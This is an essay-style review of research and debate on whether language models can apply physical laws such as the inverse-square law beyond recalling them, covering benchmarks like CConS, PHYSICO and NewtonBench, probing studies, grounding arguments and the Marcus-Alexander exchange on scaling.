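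### A monitor in a key box

Changing familiar facts can show whether a model is reasoning or only recalling. Kondo and colleagues did this with sizes in CConS, a set of 1,112 sentences generated from 139 templates. Each sentence implies that one thing is larger than another. "A key box contains a key" fits common sense, while "A key box contains a monitor" implies that this particular key box is larger than the monitor, which is unusual. A model that only recalls usual sizes gets the first comparison right and the second wrong.

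| Who answered | No sentence, only the two objects | Ordinary sentence | Sentence that contradicts common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.5% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 70.1% | 72.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-3 | 76.4% | 85.6% | 41.5% |
| People | 79.1% | 81.4% | 79.8% |

GPT-3 scored 41.5% on the contradictory sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the usual sizes often overrode what the sentence implied. Its score fell to 29.6% on contradictory sentences without "in" or "into". The small BERT model beat GPT-3 on the contradictory sentences, but only because it had learned too little about sizes to bias its answers and was guessing throughout.

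The people were paid online workers, and they were wrong about a fifth of the time in every condition, so their mistakes had little to do with common sense. Ambiguous sentences may have caused some of the mistakes. In "A desk is covered by a handkerchief", the handkerchief is meant to be larger than the desk, but a reader could easily picture a small cloth on a desk.

### Describing gravity and recognising it

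GPT-3's low scores on CConS don't show whether it could have explained what "contains" implies about size. Two studies from 2025 tested whether models could both explain a concept and use it.

In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present PHYSICO, a test of 52 concepts from high-school physics, including gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. The title refers to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat words according to how often they occur together, without understanding them. In the easy part of the test, a model reads a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name removed and picks the name from four options. In the hard part, it picks from the same four options after seeing three pairs of small grids of coloured squares, each pair showing a "before" and an "after". For gravity, a few squares might drop from a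 tree to the ground. One of the harder gravity drawings illustrates the inverse-square law.

Some grids were drawn for the test to show the central features of a concept. Others were existing visual puzzles that reminded the annotators of a concept. Random guessing would score 25% throughout.

| Who answered | Naming the concept from a definition | Grids drawn for the test | Existing puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
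| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, with grids as pictures | – | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini | – | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | – | 89.5% | 77.8% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both described every concept without a factual error, but GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on the grids drawn for the test. The people who took the test could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they were unsure of, and they scored about twice as high on these grids as GPT-4o did.

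Grids are a strange way to present physics to a language model, so the format may explain some of the errors. To test this, Yu, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and what had changed. Its descriptions were right 86.7% of the time. But each question has three pairs, so if 86.7% is the share of pairs it read correctly and the errors are independent, it would read all three correctly only about 65% of the time. Giving GPT-4 worked examples about other concepts didn't help it, and fine-tuning two small open models on grids didn't help them either. The small models had started at the level of guessing, however, so their failure to improve is weak evidence about stronger ones. DeepSeek-R1's uneven scores also suggest that the format matters. It tended to look for an exact rule that turned each "before" into its "after", which suits the existing puzzles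 but not the freer drawings.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using only text. They argue that an exam can test a student's understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, and well-chosen questions can reveal them. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will define haikus incorrectly and write them incorrectly too. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it can pass the exam and still fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

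The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example. The reported failure rate for that task is 55% because it is scaled so that guessing counts as 100%. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme. This is much like the model that explained water pressure correctly but sent the submarine to the wrong depth.

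None of these concepts is physical. The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues looked through the failures and judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them, but they didn't give the tasks to any people. For some tasks, that is hard to judge. For example, experts decided which posts from an online forum showed particular psychological biases, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with them about a given post.

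The researchers also had each model produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example about 32% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's use of the concepts was consistent but often wrong, as it failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

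### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Gravity also follows an inverse-square law, so it is a useful stand-in for light. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has to learn that law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a network of 109 million adjustable values to predict the next position, just as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it hadn't seen, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

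To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it a new task with little training data. The reasoning is that a physicist who understands orbits through gravity needs very few examples to start predicting forces, because the force follows from what the physicist already knows:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on examples of forces and let it predict the rest. They then used a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers, and applied it to the predictions for five random samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance at all. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method. From its output,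 the search program recovered the correct law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all trained on a great deal of text about Newton. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the other outcomes. The outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't include this information.

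Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can fill in the table from a single value. In the published example, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728, which gives about 0.0212 when multiplied by the outcome. The masses don't change for a single planet, so this product should be the same at every position. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or about 0.0000323. The models' predictions were mostly poor. The test used only five solar systems and older models, so this is slight evidence that a model can fail to apply a rule it can surely state.

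Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, the network had no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Its internal map of space was still poor after training, and a network can't learn a law about distance if it can't tell how far apart things are.

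Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore trained networks on plain coordinates, adding random noise to make the networks more robust. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a network's internal numbers matched the shape of the whole orbit almost perfectly and the force less well. It was apparently fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continuing the curve. When a network was given only the last two positions, its internal numbers matched the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

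The network that fitted ellipses predicted further ahead more accurately, so a system can predict better by relying on the shape of the data instead of the law behind it. The reply also doesn't refute all of the original finding, because Liu, Sanborn and colleagues showed that the force could be read from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network would use it in a new task. The vision-language models that detected depth and then answered from height show that a model can contain information without using it to answer.

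Both networks were given only coordinates, so neither study measures what a language model has learned about lamps from physics books. But the studies suggest that a model could complete sentences about lamps accurately without encoding the law.

### Finding a law that no textbook contains

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, turned the problem round. They altered real laws and had models discover the altered versions by experiment. They started from 12 laws, including those for gravity, electric force and the bending of light, and changed exponents or operations to make 108 new ones. One is a version of Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electric charges:

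F = kq₁q₂ / r³

In Coulomb's law, the force between two charges is inversely proportional to r², but the law in this test uses r³ instead. A model has at most ten rounds of measurements, and in each round it can choose up to 20 combinations of charges and distance and receive the resulting forces. If it doubles the distance and keeps the charges fixed, the force falls to an eighth, which shows that the exponent is 3 because 2³ = 8. A model that relied on memory would submit r² and fail, so each correct answer is evidence that the model followed the measurements. The score depends only on the form of the law, not on the value of the constant k.

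Zheng and colleagues present each law at three levels of complexity. At the simplest level, the model measures the quantity directly. At the other two, it gets only a consequence of that quantity, such as the time an echo takes to return when the unknown law is about the speed of sound. The model has the general principles that connect the consequence to the quantity.

| Model | Slightly altered law, measured directly | Heavily altered law, measured directly | Heavily altered law in a complex system | All tasks |
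|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |

Unlike the other two models, GPT-4.1 doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. When GPT-5 could measure the laws directly, it did almost as well with heavily altered laws as with slightly altered ones, so unfamiliarity was not its main problem. The same heavily altered laws became much harder when it had to separate their effect from the rest of the system. A tool for running programs helped weak models and slightly hurt strong ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the strong models used it to refine the first formula that fitted reasonably well instead of looking for a better one.

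NewtonBench makes the task easier because the model knows which quantities it can vary. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this criticism of recent interactive tests in general, and its own simulated worlds have more unusual force laws. In an everyday question about lamps, much of the difficulty is noticing that both light output and distance matter.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with research problems. They added new terms to published formulas and had models recover the modified formulas from simulated experiments. In one problem, the published formula describes how the shaking from an earthquake weakens with distance, and the new term accounts for the energy that the rock absorbs along the way. The difference is similar to that between a lamp seen on a clear night and one seen in fog. A model got half marks for the published formula and full marks only for the complete new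 formula.

GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7% and GPT-5.5 58.3%. The other 11 models scored between 33% and 52%. Submitting the published formula every time and ignoring the change would score 50%, and most of the models did no better than that on average. They couldn't have reached these scores from memory, because even Claude Opus 5.5 had recalled fewer than half of the formulas in advance. The models must have inferred a good deal from the simulated data, but they tended to miss the added term.

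Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorted the cases in which a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed to find the correct law on NewtonBench. The most common type of failure was a claim that the model's own measurements didn't support. In roughly a quarter of the failures, the model noted that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. They then added a program that made the model record its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. This raised the number of correct laws by up to 19.9% compared with the best alternative method. Since the physics hadn't changed, some of the failures had come from poor record-keeping.

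### How far the objections go

People also fail to use rules they know, as more than a quarter of those polled did with the car wash question. But on tests of rule use that both people and models took, people did much better than the models of the time. People's scores on CConS barely fell when a sentence contradicted common sense, whereas GPT-3's score halved. By 2026, the best models had caught up with people on at least one such test, the everyday pairs in which changing a word or two reverses the right choice.

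The objection about format is a fair one against PHYSICO. The three models in Dan's 2026 test did far better with exact descriptions than with pictures, and someone who saw only the picture scores might have concluded that the models didn't know what "fits" means. The objection is weaker against Huang and colleagues' altered formulas, because the models wrote their answers as Python programs both when recalling the published formula and when recovering the new one.

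Newer models do better on the whole. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), twelve models solved more than 95% of a set of calculations in quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles, and newer models generally beat older ones from the same family. These calculations use established rules, so they separate recall from use less sharply than an altered law does. On the altered formulas, GPT-6 scored 14.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1%, ten points below the older GPT-5.5.

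Newer results suggest that the gap between knowing a rule and using it has narrowed a great deal in the strongest models, and that it appears mainly when the model has to discover the change for itself. The scores of GPT-3 on CConS and GPT-4o on PHYSICO are therefore a poor guide to models of late 2026.

### If light fell with the cube of distance

NewtonBench has no law about how bright a lamp looks, but its altered version of Coulomb's law is easy to adapt. In an imaginary world, the light reaching a surface is inversely proportional to the cube of its distance from the lamp, and everything else is as usual. Nora holds her white card between the same two bare lamps, 10 metres from the near one and 30 metres from the far one. The far lamp gives out 20 times as much light. Somebody switches on one lamp at a time. Which lamp lights the card more strongly, or do they light it equally, or is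 it impossible to tell?

The far lamp is three times as far away and has 20 times the output. Under the real inverse-square law, it lights the card 20/9 times as strongly as the near lamp, so the answer is the far lamp. Under the cube law, the ratio is 20/3³ = 20/27, or about 0.74, so the answer is the near lamp. The laws give different answers because 20 lies between 9 and 27. If the far lamp had 5 or 40 times the output, both laws would give the same answer, which would not show which law was used.

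A model that always picks the nearer lamp would also get this question right, so it needs companions:

| How the answer is chosen | 5 times the output | 20 times | 27 times | 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube law (correct here) | Near | Near | Equal | Far |
| Remembered inverse-square law | Near | Far | Far | Far |
| The nearer lamp always wins | Near | Near | Near | Near |
| The stronger lamp always wins | Far | Far | Far | Far |

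The same questions should also appear with the real law as a control, because a wrong answer could otherwise mean that the model can't do the arithmetic. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses this design, with one simulated room that follows ordinary physics and 14 that each change one law.

A model is less likely to guess the right answer by luck when the answer is a number. For example, it could be asked how far away a lamp with 20 times the output must be to light a card as strongly as a lamp 10 metres away. Under the real inverse-square law, the distance is 10 × √20, or about 45 metres. Under a hypothetical inverse-cube law, it is 10 × ∛20, or about 27 metres. In a harder version, the model is told only that a lamp lights the card eight times as strongly from 10 metres as from 20, so it has to work out the exponent before it can calculate the distance.

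A careful answer might include the objection that a world with a cube law is impossible. A sphere's area grows only as d², so under the cube law the total light crossing it falls as 1/d, halving each time the distance doubles. This objection deserves credit, and the question can prevent it by stating that light fades as it travels. In a space with four dimensions, a cube law would hold without any loss of light, because the boundary of a sphere would grow as d³. Physicists have written about such spaces, so the cube law may have appeared in a model's training data.

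The best follow-up questions are about consequences that aren't stated in the altered law. Apparent size should stay the same, since the change doesn't affect lines of sight. The brightness of the illuminated shop sign is less obvious. At twice the distance, an eighth as much light reaches the eye, but the sign still covers a quarter of its former visible area, so each patch looks half as bright. Whether the sign looks dimmer from across the street has two defensible answers in the real world, but under the altered law the only defensible answer is yes.

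## Can these relations be learned from text alone?

A model trained only on text has never seen a lamp, but much of its training text was written by people who have. Researchers disagree about whether such text is enough to learn how the physical world works. Some think physical common sense requires grounding, meaning a connection between words and perception or action, because writers leave out what every reader has already seen. Others think text contains enough indirect evidence about the world for a good enough predictor to learn the world's structure.

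### What writers leave out

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argue for grounding language in experience of the world. They describe five widening "world scopes" from which a system could learn: a small collection of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social life. They accept that text alone had taken models a long way, but argue that people understand each other because they share experience of the world, and that a system without this experience will lack whatever speakers take for granted. Perception should be enough to learn how distance changes the appearance of lamps and cats, because anyone who watches a lantern being carried away sees it dim.

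Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known example in an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, everyone knows that the object moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, and he concluded that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it. He argued that text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the world, and that babies learn most of the rest by watching.

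Current models answer the table question easily, but it no longer tests LeCun's claim. The interview's transcript explains what happens to the object, and it may be in the training data of any model trained on the web since then. In 2024, Freethink published a trickier question of the same kind. In it, Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, spins the plate upside down several times and counts the vegetables that remain on top. The answer is zero, because they have fallen off. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered one or two, apparently because they treated the question as one about which of the three are vegetables. Both models accept pictures, so a lack of pictures in training can't explain the mistake.

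LeCun's later criticism, in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), is less about what text contains. He argues that developers can train a language model on common questions but not on the endless variety of rare ones, so a model that seemed clever can suddenly fail on a basic notion because of a question's wording. He wants systems to learn a "world model", which predicts how an action will change a situation. If he is right, a model will handle the usual questions about lamps but fail unpredictably on unusual versions.

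### What a good predictor might recover

The argument that text is enough rests on the training task, which is to predict the next word. Novels contain sentences like "The headlights grew brighter as the lorry came nearer", and sailors write about lighthouses that they could see long after the lamps on the quay had disappeared. None of these sentences states how a light's output and its distance combine to determine how bright it looks. But a model that represents both quantities can predict the next word better across these sentences than one that only associates "far" with "dim". Training favors better predictions, so a large enough model might come to represent both without any book explaining them.

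LeCun accepts much of this reasoning, including that prediction can teach a system about the world, but he disagrees that text is rich enough to learn from. In the 2022 interview, he called prediction the best available route to intelligence and said intelligence may well be "just statistics". He wanted to train on video instead of text. Video turned out to be much harder, because a model can give a probability to every word in a dictionary but not to every possible next frame.

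The argument for text is incomplete, because a model can predict better without learning the underlying law. The orbit network, for example, predicted the planets' positions accurately without yielding the law of gravity.

### Alexander, Marcus and the broken prompts

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus began the most detailed public argument about scale by publishing simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. For example, when a prompt described two trophies on a table and one more being added, GPT-2 output a total of five. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis later published similar mistakes by GPT-3. In one of their stories, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw.

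In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reran many of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 for his post *My Bet*. The newer version's output now had the legs taken off the table. Alexander argued that critics keep finding tasks that supposedly need real understanding, and that a larger model then solves them within a year or two. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning their whole collection, including the prompts that GPT-3 had originally passed.

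| Who ran the test | Prompts | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2022 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | Newer GPT-3 | 5 to 7 |
| Alexander, 2022 | 6 that the first GPT-3 had failed | Newer GPT-3 | 4.5 |
| Davis and Marcus, 2022 | 80, passed and failed | Newer GPT-3 | 40 |
| A forum user, 2023 | The 15 prompts Alexander used | GPT-4 | 15 |

The first version of GPT-3 that Davis and Marcus tested had passed 45% of their tests, so the newer version's 50% on their strict grading was hardly an improvement. With 80 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 points. Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had retested only the earlier failures, so he could detect improvements but not new errors. The newer version, for instance, failed an arithmetic problem about frogs on a log that the older one had solved.

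GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, so chance alone would have produced some of Alexander's successes. If every prompt had a 45% chance of success on each run, rerunning six failures on an unchanged model would give about 2.7 correct answers. Alexander's 4.5 is higher, but six prompts are too few to show much.

The GPT-4 result in *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) is harder to dismiss. Readers objected that the prompts were probably in GPT-4's training data by then. One reader replied that the published posts mostly showed wrong completions, so copying them would not have helped. GPT-4 also did just as well on a couple of prompts that the forum user had reworded.

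In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus argued that newer models had more data about word sequences but still no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical reasoning within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. Nobody held the contest, but GPT-4 did fail Davis and Aaronson's eclipse questions in 2023, and *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) based the claim in its title on 21 more problems. Yet *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023) found that GPT-4 scored far higher than its predecessor on a standard test of whether students understand force and motion. Both men's forecasts about GPT-4 were therefore right, since old mistakes disappeared and new ones were easy to find.

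Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly about what a world model is. Marcus thinks it is a distinct ability that pattern-matching lacks and that symbolic programs might supply. Alexander thinks it is what pattern-matching becomes when the patterns are deep enough. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. A single child's score is weak evidence, but the question is a good one because Marcus infers a missing ability from silly mistakes, and people make silly mistakes too.

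Alexander also made five forecasts. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and would be good enough, say, to beat a ten-year-old. The best models' scores on SimpleBench passed the adult average in September 2026, so this seems close to coming true, though nobody has tested the models against children. The last three forecasts remain open because they concern how the first generally intelligent system will work. Alexander thought it 60% likely that such a system would need a fundamental change of approach. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance at 90% and accepted two of the forecasts as bets.

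A related bet ended in 2025. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reported that an image generator had correctly drawn all five scenes he had agreed on with a reader three years earlier, such as a llama with a bell on its tail. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but found new scenes that the same model got wrong, and predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

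The exchange between Alexander and Marcus gives good reason not to treat any particular mistake as permanent, but it is weak evidence about what models can learn from text alone. GPT-4 was larger than GPT-3, but OpenAI had also trained it on pictures and on people's judgements of its answers. Marcus complained at the time that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or training data, so nobody outside the company could explain its successes or predict its failures. For the same reason, Alexander can't credit GPT-4's improvement to text and size, and Marcus can't use GPT-4's failures to show what a model trained only on text must lack.

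### What probes can prove

Another way to find out what text teaches is to look inside a model that has had nothing else. For this, researchers use probes, like the ones that detected depth in vision-language models. Suppose a model reads the name of a city, and h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in one of its layers at that moment. A probe for latitude is a formula such as

latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

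The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that work best for some cities, then test the formula on others. If it also works on those, the model's numbers contain information about latitude in a form that is easy to read out.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. A probe on the largest model accounted for roughly nine tenths of the variation in latitude and longitude among places around the world. The model presumably learned the layout from which places people mention together and from pages that list coordinates.

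Colour gives a similar result. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the distances between colour words inside text-only models with the distances between the colours as people see them. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) looked for knowledge of size in word vectors, which are simpler than language models. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings*, they drew a line from the vectors for words like "small" to those for words like "large" and measured where each animal's vector fell along it. The resulting order resembled people's ratings of the animals' size, so text contains some information about size despite reporting bias.

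A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe extracts. It may not even prove that the model computed that information, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, recommend training the same kind of probe on a control task with randomly assigned answers. If the probe does well on that too, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model computed the information.

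To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. A probe recovered the position of the pieces, and when the researchers altered the internal position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce a working model of whatever generated it. But an essay in The Gradient points out that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while there is no reason to think that written descriptions determine the whole physical world. For example, a description of a lantern may omit the fog that makes it look dimmer.

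A probe for apparent brightness would need particular care. Taking logarithms of the inverse-square law gives

log F = log L − 2 log d − log 4π

which is a sum of separate terms for luminosity and distance. If a model stored log L and log d in different places and never combined them, a probe could still learn the weights 1 and −2 and predict log F perfectly. The probe would have applied the law, not the model.

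Researchers could avoid this problem by altering the model's stored distance so that one lamp is twice as far away, then finding the change in stored luminosity that restores the model's original answer about which lamp looks brighter. If the model uses the inverse-square law, restoring the answer should take four times the luminosity. If it divides luminosity by distance without squaring it, twice should be enough, and if it ignores luminosity, no change will restore the answer.

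### How closely models match people's senses

Researchers can also compare models' answers with people's reports of what they perceive. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave GPT models only written descriptions and asked them to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, speech sounds, tastes, instrument sounds and levels of loudness. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six areas. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained on pictures, was not consistently better at judging colours.

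Loudness is the closest of the six to apparent brightness, but it is one of the easier ones to rate without hearing anything. If the description gives sound levels in decibels, a model can rate 60 and 65 as more alike than 60 and 90 by comparing the numbers. The results for colour and pitch are more impressive. The models' ratings reproduced the way people see violet and red as related, though they lie at opposite ends of the spectrum, and hear notes an octave apart as alike, though one has twice the frequency of the other. But people have written a great deal about colour wheels and octaves, so the models may have learned these patterns from explicit descriptions rather than from faint traces in the text.

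Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a clearer limit when they compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, less close on how strongly people experience the thing it names through each sense, and furthest away on which parts of the body people use to deal with it. Models that had learned from pictures were closer to people on the visual ratings.

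This supports Bisk and colleagues' view that perception and action are steps beyond text. But the ratings measure how much people associate a word with a sense, not whether they know a physical relation. Someone could misjudge how strongly people associate "lantern" with sight and still know that lanterns look dimmer from farther away.

Lee and Lim (2024) make a stronger claim in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*. They gave models 50 labelled examples of two kinds of phrase, such as those that rhyme and those that don't, and asked them to sort new ones. Across ten such tasks, six models trained only on text averaged between 44.8% and 60.4% correct, where guessing would get 50%. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't help. GPT-4o did much better. Lee and Lim suggest that its training on pictures may be the reason, but their tests of open models trained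 on pictures did not explain the size of the improvement.

Most of these tasks don't need sight or hearing, because the text itself shows whether a phrase ends with a full stop or contains a capital letter. A more likely obstacle is that models receive text in fragments of several letters, which makes spelling hard to inspect. Claude 2's best score, 77.5%, was on rhyme, the only task about sound. So the low scores show that a model can fail to pick up something fully present in its text, but they don't show that lack of perception is the cause.

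### Better tests than the lamp

The two positions predict much the same result for ordinary questions about brightness and distance, because so many books describe the relation. Someone who believes in grounding can therefore expect a text-only model to pass and attribute the result to the books. Failure would be more informative, because it would show that a model can miss a relation that people have written down many times.

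A better test would use relations that everyone has seen but few people have described. For example, Nora is on a flat beach, and two friends, each 1.7 metres tall, stand 5 and 50 metres away. Whose head appears higher in her view? The top of a head appears above the horizon by an angle of about (1.7 − e)/d radians, where e is the height of Nora's eyes and d is the friend's distance. The answer therefore depends on where her eyes are:

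| Nora's eye height | Near friend's head | Far friend's head | Which appears higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m, sitting on the sand | 10° above the horizon | 1° above | Near |
| 1.7 m, standing on a low step | On the horizon | On the horizon | Neither |
| 3.7 m, on a lifeguard's tower | 22° below the horizon | 2° below | Far |

Many vision-language models were misled by the shortcut that farther things are higher in the picture, which works only when the viewer is above the things, as on a tower. Manuals of perspective drawing explain how an object's height in the picture depends on the horizon, so this relation does appear in text, but far more rarely than the fact that a lamp looks dimmer from farther away.

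For brightness, a similar test is to ask whether a lamplit page looks darker when the lamp is moved twice as far from the book or when the reader is. Doubling the lamp's distance cuts the light on the page to a quarter, but doubling the reader's distance doesn't change how bright each patch of the page looks, as with the illuminated shop sign. Anyone who has read by lamplight has seen both effects, but the rule "farther means dimmer" predicts a darker page in both cases.

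These questions need a control whose answer is easier to learn from books than from looking. The outline of a person's face on a bathroom mirror is half the face's real height at any distance, because the reflection appears as far behind the glass as the person is in front of it. People seldom notice this, though they look into mirrors every day, but writers on optics explain it. If text leaves out what everyone sees, a text-only model should do better on the mirror question than on the beach questions, while people should do better on the beach questions. If large models can infer unstated relations from traces in text, their beach scores should rise towards their mirror scores as the models get larger.

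Most leading commercial models have learned from pictures as well as text, so testing them can't show whether text alone is enough. A decisive test would compare pairs of models of the same size, trained on the same text, with one model in each pair also trained on pictures or video. The 2023 experiment with small models trained on captions was a first attempt. Researchers would need to repeat it with much larger models and keep the questions private, because publishing them would make them unreliable as a test, as happened with LeCun's table example.

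LeCun's claim covers every possible text-trained model, so he should change his mind if even one clearly matched sighted people on new questions of this kind, in any reasonable wording. Alexander, who in 2022 described himself as close to evenly divided on whether scaling is sufficient, should move towards Marcus's position if the text-only models stopped improving well below people's level while matching models also trained on pictures kept getting better. If the models trained on pictures stopped improving too, that would favour either Bisk and colleagues' view that models also need to learn by acting, or Marcus's view that their design has to change.
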